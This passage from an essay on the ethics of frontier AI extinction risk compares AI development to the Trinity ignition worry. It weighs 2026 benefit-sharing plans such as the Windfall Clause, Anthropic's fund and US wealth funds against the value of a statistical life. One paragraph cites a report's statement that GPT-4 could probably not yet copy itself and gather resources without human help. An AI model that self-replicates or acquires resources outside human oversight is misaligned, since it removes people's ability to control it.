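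Most of the physicists thought ignition very unlikely, and three of them examined the question more closely. In a 1946 report, they concluded that heated air would always lose more energy as radiation than nuclear reactions could supply, so a spreading reaction was unlikely at any temperature. But they called further work "highly desirable" because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

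The main risk the people in charge accepted was therefore that a reassuring argument contained a mistake. Hansson gives a similar example. After checking that a revolver is empty, he would say he knows it is unloaded, but he would still refuse to let someone point it at his head and pull the trigger. It is reasonable to ask for more proof when the stakes are higher. Waiting had also become easier by the time of the test, since Germany had surrendered two months earlier.

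Nobody asked people in other countries whether they accepted the risk. A farmer in a neutral country might have gained from a quicker end to the war, but the United States owned the bomb, and he would have died if the calculations had been wrong.

We now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but this does not show that the decision to test was right. Steigleder imagines that Smith aims a pistol at Jones and pulls the trigger without knowing whether it is loaded. The pistol turns out to be empty, but Smith still should not have done it. The physicists behaved much better than Smith, because they investigated before the test. Their example supports taking a risk of this kind only after a serious effort to show that the disaster cannot happen.

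The physicists could calculate how much energy the air would gain and lose, but AI developers have no comparable calculation, and estimates of extinction risk from AI are mostly personal judgements. An estimate of 3% is 10,000 times the limit that Buck attributed to Compton. Häggström sees a similarity between the 1946 report and OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, released in 2023. The company wrote that GPT-4 was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources without human help, and that the risks needed further research. GPT-4 did not cause a catastrophe, but the same statement would be much less reassuring about a far more capable system.

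### Whether it matters that developers would die too

AI developers would die with everyone else in an extinction, as the Trinity physicists would have. Unlike the protected class in Hansson's divided society, they have no safe place to retreat to. This counts in their favour. A developer who risks his own life does not value other people's lives less than his own, at least as far as extinction is concerned, and he probably believes the risk is worth taking.

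According to Häggström, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the catastrophic risk from AI at between 10% and 25% in 2023.

An AI founder's willingness to take a gamble does not show that it is a good one for anyone else. A founder and a villager could value their lives equally and still reasonably disagree about a 10% risk, because the villager is much less likely to benefit. The founder's willingness is evidence about his own prospects, and perhaps about his temperament, since cautious people are less likely to start AI companies.

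Häggström's taxi driver would die in the canal with his passengers if the jump failed, but that does not entitle him to jump the bridge after they say no. Hansson argues more generally that risking your own life to earn a fortune differs morally from risking somebody else's. AI developers risk both, and accepting the danger to themselves does not settle whether they may endanger others.

In Fletcher's aircraft example, the risk is one-sided even though the pilot is in far more danger from a crash than the family in the house below. The family poses no danger to him, and his presence on board gives them no control over the flight. Passengers may be reassured that the pilot would die with them, but unlike the family, they chose to board. Similarly, AI developers would die in a catastrophe too, but that gives the other people they endanger neither a share of any cures AI produces nor a vote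 on when it is launched.

### What "equitable" leaves open

Hansson calls his rule a preliminary proposal that still needs specifying. If "equitable" means that everyone exposed to a risk must receive an equal share of the gains, the objection to AI would again apply to most other industries. Airlines, for example, do not share their profits with the people under their flight paths. If it means only that nobody's share may be trivial, a developer might satisfy the rule by giving everyone exposed one useful vaccine and keeping all the other gains.

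Steigleder's conditions for unequal risks are more specific. He accepts an unequal arrangement if a more equal one would leave even the worst-off people less protected, if those people have opportunities to leave the disadvantaged group, and if those who gain more contribute more to helping the victims. But he wrote these conditions mainly for a single society, and no common institution makes American shareholders contribute to the protection of Azerbaijani villagers.

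The phrase "social system" is also vague. A developer could argue that frontier AI is part of modern technology, which has benefited the girl overall. If she has 65 years left, a 3% risk of extinction takes about two years off her life expectancy, and vaccines and modern farming may well have added more than that. But she would keep those benefits if nobody built frontier AI. In Hansson's example, the neighbours of each factory put up with a risk in return for a benefit that depends on the other factory's neighbours doing the same, whereas the girl's vaccines do not depend on her putting up with frontier AI.

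Jeb's case raises the opposite problem. He gains so little from air travel that Hansson's rule might let him ground every aircraft. The reference article *Risk Ethics* calls it a major challenge to find a principled compromise between counting everyone's benefits and counting only those of the person exposed. Hansson's rule attempts such a compromise, but it works better for people who exchange risks and benefits than for someone who lives apart from others, as Jeb does.

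The vagueness of "equitable" matters for only some of the people exposed to risk from frontier AI. For a person with no access and nothing else to gain, the system fails the requirement of advantage however we define "equitable", and a 3% risk is too large to dismiss as we might dismiss Jeb's. But a woman with 10% access may expect to gain a great deal from AI while getting far less than a shareholder does. To judge whether the system is equitable for her, we would need to know what share she could fairly claim.

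## Whether sharing the gains would justify the risk

Hansson's rule requires a system of risk-taking to be fair to the people it exposes, but it does not specify what share of the gains they should get. Bostrom and colleagues linked that share to the risk. Under their Risk Compensation Principle, policymakers should consider arranging compensation for people put at risk by others. The compensation is for the risk itself, so it is due even if no harm follows.

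Courts mostly do the opposite, making a careless driver pay only if he hits someone. That is good enough if the victim survives and the driver has money or insurance. The principle matters most where damages would come too late or not at all, for instance because the victim is dead or the person responsible cannot pay.

### Why payment cannot wait for the disaster

Extinction is the extreme case, because nobody would be left to pay or to sue. A developer could compensate the girl in Azerbaijan only by paying her now or by promising to pay her if the project succeeds. She would collect on the promise only if humanity survives, so it has to be larger than a payment now to be worth as much to her. If the risk is p, it has to be 1/(1 − p) times as large. To match $1,000 now, she would need about $1,031 later at a 3% risk and $1,250 at a 20% risk. The adjustment is modest, so a promise could replace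 cash if she could rely on it. But she would have to enforce it against a company that had just become enormously rich.

AI developers also have less reason for caution because no one could sue them for causing extinction. A chemical company, by contrast, takes care partly because a leak could bankrupt it. A charge that rose with the risk could restore this incentive. But under the main plans for sharing the gains from AI, payments depend on profits or share prices, so a developer that doubled the chance of extinction would owe nothing extra.

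Bostrom and colleagues caution in a footnote that making a company pay for the harm it risks, while ignoring the good it does for others, could give it worse incentives than ignoring both. Suppose a project would bring the world benefits worth 100, of which the company would capture 10, and would impose risks worth 20. If the company had to pay for the risks, it would lose 10, so it would abandon a project that does far more good than harm.

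This is a reason to count benefits in kind. If the girl gets a free vaccine that exists because of frontier AI, the developer has already given her part of what it owes her. But benefits to other people, however large, do not reduce what it owes her. A defender who counts them goes back to adding up everyone's gains and losses, which premise 1 of the objection rules out.

### The plans in late 2026

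Benefit-sharing, meaning a binding arrangement that gives the people exposed to the risk part of the gains, is still mostly an idea. The most detailed plan is the Windfall Clause. According to EA Forum's *Windfall Clause*, Bostrom first proposed it and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group then at Oxford, developed it. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) describes a contract that a company would sign voluntarily but could not then escape. The company would have to give away part of any profits that amounted to a substantial share of the world's economic output. In the paper's illustration, the company gives away more of each extra dollar as its profits grow.

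| Annual profit as a share of world output | Part of the profit in this bracket that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| up to 0.1% | nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| above 10% | 50% |

A company with profits equal to 2% of world output would give away about a tenth of them. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had reached the 20% bracket, and OpenAI and Anthropic, which were still making operating losses in the autumn of 2026, would owe nothing. The low expected payments are part of the plan's appeal. Directors of an American company have to act in its interests, and O'Keefe and colleagues argue that they can sign the clause because it will probably cost the company little. But low expected payments are also poor compensation for the girl, who bears the risk whether or not the company ever earns a windfall.

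Competition could also undermine the clause, as its designers recognised. If signing makes a company less able to reinvest, a rival that refused to sign may win the race and owe nothing. Companies could avoid this by signing together. As of 2025, the EA Forum entry still described the clause as a proposed mechanism.

OpenAI has gone further in one respect, because the OpenAI Foundation already owns its stake and doesn't have to wait for a windfall or rely on shareholders' goodwill. In 2026 the foundation committed $1 billion, about 12 cents for each person alive, to build up its grantmaking, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*.

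Anthropic's seven founders promised a larger sum when they all pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, as Fortune (2026) reported in June. Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) valued this pledge at $112 billion at the offer price. The company also matches share pledges from about half its employees, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

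The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) sets out the terms of Anthropic's own fund, which were subject to shareholders' approval when the company announced them in October. The fund gets 5% of the shares, and the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a baseline it had yet to announce. Inquisitr reported that the fund, the employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts could provide $156 billion. That figure seems to leave out the founders, because their $112 billion and the fund's shares, worth about $75 billion, add up to more than $156 billion. Including the founders brings the total to $268 billion, or 18% of the company, which is close to the "roughly 20%" that Anthropic says it will dedicate to the public good.

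The fund could make payments to "specific populations", but Anthropic has not said which. It set the fund up as a limited liability company, which has to disclose less than an American foundation and, unlike one, does not have to give away at least 5% of its assets each year. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor quoted by Boston 25 News, thought the announcement was more a statement of future plans than a present act. Elon Musk responded that Anthropic should give the shares directly to the public. He then promised every child in America one share in SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI.

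Musk's offer was worth about $146 a child in October. Mint's *Trump thanks 'legendary' friend Elon Musk for pledging SpaceX shares* reported that he had agreed to deliver the shares through Trump Accounts, government-backed savings accounts open only to American children. Children in other countries, such as Azerbaijan, would therefore get no shares, though they run the same risk of extinction.

Most of the plans that involve governments are limited to the United States. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, note that Sam Altman, Donald Trump, Senator Bernie Sanders and California governor Gavin Newsom have all proposed an American wealth fund that holds shares in AI companies. Under Altman's version, six companies would each give the US government 5% of their shares, worth about $800 billion in total. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To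 5% Stake To US Government* reported that OpenAI had offered between 1% and 5% of its own equity after more than a year of talks with White House officials. *'The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us'* (Hale, 2026) reported that Sanders wants the public to own half of the companies. Cameron (2026), who opposes the idea in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, values that portfolio at $7 trillion.

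The table divides each sum equally among the world's 8.3 billion people, which none of these plans would actually do.

| Plan | Who could benefit | Legal force in late 2026 | Equal share for everyone alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | anyone | a proposal, binding on a company that signs | nothing now; $59 a year if a company earned $5 trillion |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | whoever the Foundation chooses | it owns the shares but owes nobody a grant | about $20 at its value at the end of 2025 |
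| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | whoever the company chooses | announced, with many terms unsettled | about $9 |
| Pledges by Anthropic's founders | whoever the founders choose | a public promise | about $13 |
| Musk's SpaceX shares | American children | a public promise | about $1.30 |
| Altman's plan for a US fund | Americans | a proposal | about $96 |
| Sanders's plan for a US fund | Americans | a proposal | about $840 |

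The plans that could reach the girl leave the choice to a company, its founders or a foundation, and the plans with the most money are for Americans. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly note that taxes mainly benefit citizens of the state that collects them. An American wealth fund could even worsen the mismatch between countries. Americans who own no shares would gain from frontier AI, while people abroad would bear the same risk and gain nothing, and American voters would have one more reason to approve of taking the risk.

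### What a 1% risk of death would cost

Some of these sums are very large, but so is the number of people exposed to the risk. The $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI was seeking in September 2026 comes to about $170 for each person alive, and the $1.25 trillion it settled for comes to about $150. To pay either amount, the owners would have to give away the whole company, and its price would collapse if they tried to sell it all at once.

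Governments usually judge whether $170 is a lot to pay for a risk of death by using the value of a statistical life, a figure based on how people trade small risks against money. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,370 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation uses that value, in 2024 prices, to judge road safety projects. An Indian road ministry study put the cost of a death in a crash at about 9.1 million rupees, or roughly $100,000. The two figures come from different methods, but they show the size of the gap between the countries.

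| | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a statistical life | $13.7 million | about $100,000 |
| Payment for a 1% risk of death | $137,000 | about $1,000 |
| Payment for a 3% risk of death | $411,000 | about $3,000 |
| Risk that $170 would cover | 1 in 80,000 | about 1 in 590 |

Handing over all of OpenAI would cover about one eight-hundredth of the compensation for a 1% risk at the American value, and about a sixth at the Indian value. Compensating everyone on Earth for that risk at the American value would take more than $1,100 trillion, over nine times what the world produces in a year.

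The method is poorly suited to these calculations. Its values come from small risks, and a worker who accepts $1,370 for a 1-in-10,000 chance of death might want far more than a hundred times as much for a 1-in-100 chance. Hardly anyone would accept certain death for $13.7 million. The method also assumes that the rest of the world carries on after a death. A miner who takes a dangerous job for the money knows that his wife can spend it if he dies, but extinction would kill her too.

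Another problem with the figures for poor countries is that people with little money can pay little for safety, however much they want to live, so a low value mostly reflects their poverty. A person may demand much more to accept a new danger than she could afford to pay to avoid it, and the girl has to accept one. If compensation followed the official values, the poorest people would be the cheapest to endanger. Equal payments avoid ranking lives this way, and they would help poor people more than rich ones.

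### How far growth would change the comparison

A payment of $1,100 trillion is also impossible because the world doesn't have enough goods for people to buy with it. Success might change that. Bostrom and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that cheap human-level AI could multiply world output by several orders of magnitude within a few years.

World output is now about $120 trillion a year, or $14,500 a person. If it grew a hundredfold and a tenth of it were shared equally, each person would get about $145,000 a year, more than the American price of a 1% risk. If it grew tenfold, each person would get $14,500 a year, enough to cover the Indian price in less than a month and the American price in a little over nine years.

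Growth would also make payments under the Windfall Clause much larger. A company with profits equal to a tenth of world output would have to give away about 1.8% of that output. Today this would be about $260 a year for each person, and after hundredfold growth about $26,000. So if AI is as productive as its most optimistic supporters expect, adequate compensation would cost the owners a small part of their gains, and they would have a poor excuse for refusing to pay it.

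No economy has ever grown that fast, however, and a developer who relies on such growth to justify the risk should be willing to put the promise in a contract now. One way is to give shares to everyone exposed to the risk, so that they have a claim on the future gains before anyone knows whether the project will succeed. They could sell the shares if they needed money sooner, although poor people might then sell cheaply to the investors who already own most of the company.

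On one of Jones's assumptions, even unlimited money would justify an extinction risk of only 2.6%, so money may not be enough if the estimate of a 3% risk is about right. Access to life-extending medicine could then matter more to a person than any of the cash payments in the table.

### Dignity and price

In the *Groundwork*, Kant distinguished between what has a price and what has dignity. Something with a price can be replaced by an equivalent without loss. Persons have dignity, so nothing is equivalent to them. This seems to count against paying people for a risk to their lives.

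A government can use an official value of life to decide how much to spend on crash barriers without offering to sell anybody's life. Accepting money for taking risks is not degrading in itself either. Scaffolders and deep-sea divers earn more because their work is dangerous, and few Kantians would say they have sold their dignity. They can ask for more money or better equipment, or refuse the job.

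Payment becomes a problem when it is meant to replace the diver's answer. Suppose growth made one company so rich that it could give every living person $1 million. That would cover a 7% risk of extinction at the American value, and would be ten times the amount needed to cover certain death at the Indian value. If compensation were enough to justify a risk, becoming rich would therefore give the company the right to impose almost any risk on poor people.

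If a millionaire raced his sports car past a village school every morning and sent each household a cheque, the parents might cash the cheques and still want him to slow down. They would be right to think that the money does not settle whether he may keep racing there, even if every family ended up better off. By paying them, he has at most answered the complaint that they bear the risk of his fun without compensation.

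The law treats compensation as one of several conditions a state must meet to take somebody's land. A government that wants to build a railway can often force a family to give up its house, but besides paying, it needs a law that allows the purchase, a public purpose, and usually a court where the family can object. A railway company that knocked down the house without meeting these other conditions would still have done something wrong, even if it paid the full price. It is hard to see why a company should need less authority to risk the family's lives than to take their house.

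Sharing the gains would not be enough to justify a catastrophic risk. Fair terms would also require that the people exposed have a say in whether and how fast the work goes ahead, that developers reduce the danger as far as they reasonably can, and that someone independent can check developers' claims and stop them. More money would not make up for a missing condition, so a developer that skipped its safety tests could not put this right by paying a larger dividend.

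Payment has a legitimate role if people can refuse it. Giving everyone a veto would stop almost any large project, so elected representatives or voters would have to decide collectively. Azerbaijan's parliament could consider an offer that included a share of the gains, limits on the risk and a right to inspect, and it could accept or refuse on the girl's behalf. Such an offer would protect her dignity better than an unrequested cheque. But a refusal would have to affect what the developer does, because a developer that would go ahead anyway is asking only for approval.

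Even a real offer could put unfair pressure on poor countries. A government that cannot pay its nurses may agree to a danger that a rich one would reject. One remedy is to compensate people for the risks that companies have already imposed on them, however they vote on the next system. The developers would then be paying what they owe, and voters who rejected the next system would lose only the gains from it.

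Wealth funds could also discourage governments from regulating AI companies. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may want the American government as a shareholder partly as insurance against regulation. A government with $800 billion in AI shares would lose money whenever it made the companies slow down. That is a reason for caution about Altman's plan and a stronger one about Sanders's, though a government that owned half of a company might also be able to tell it what to do. The votes attached to the shares would determine whether the public gained more control or only a greater financial interest in rapid development.

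O'Keefe and colleagues thought that everyone should have some voice in the Windfall Clause because it is meant to benefit everyone. They suggested electing the people who distribute the money, or letting individuals challenge them in court. But these measures would give people a say only in how the gains are spent, after the danger has passed. The girl's complaint is also about whether anyone may run the risk in the first place.

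Shares could in principle give people a say earlier, but the companies' current structures make that difficult. Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the votes, and a trust chooses most of the directors. If everyone else on Earth received an equal part of the remaining shares, the founders could still outvote them combined.
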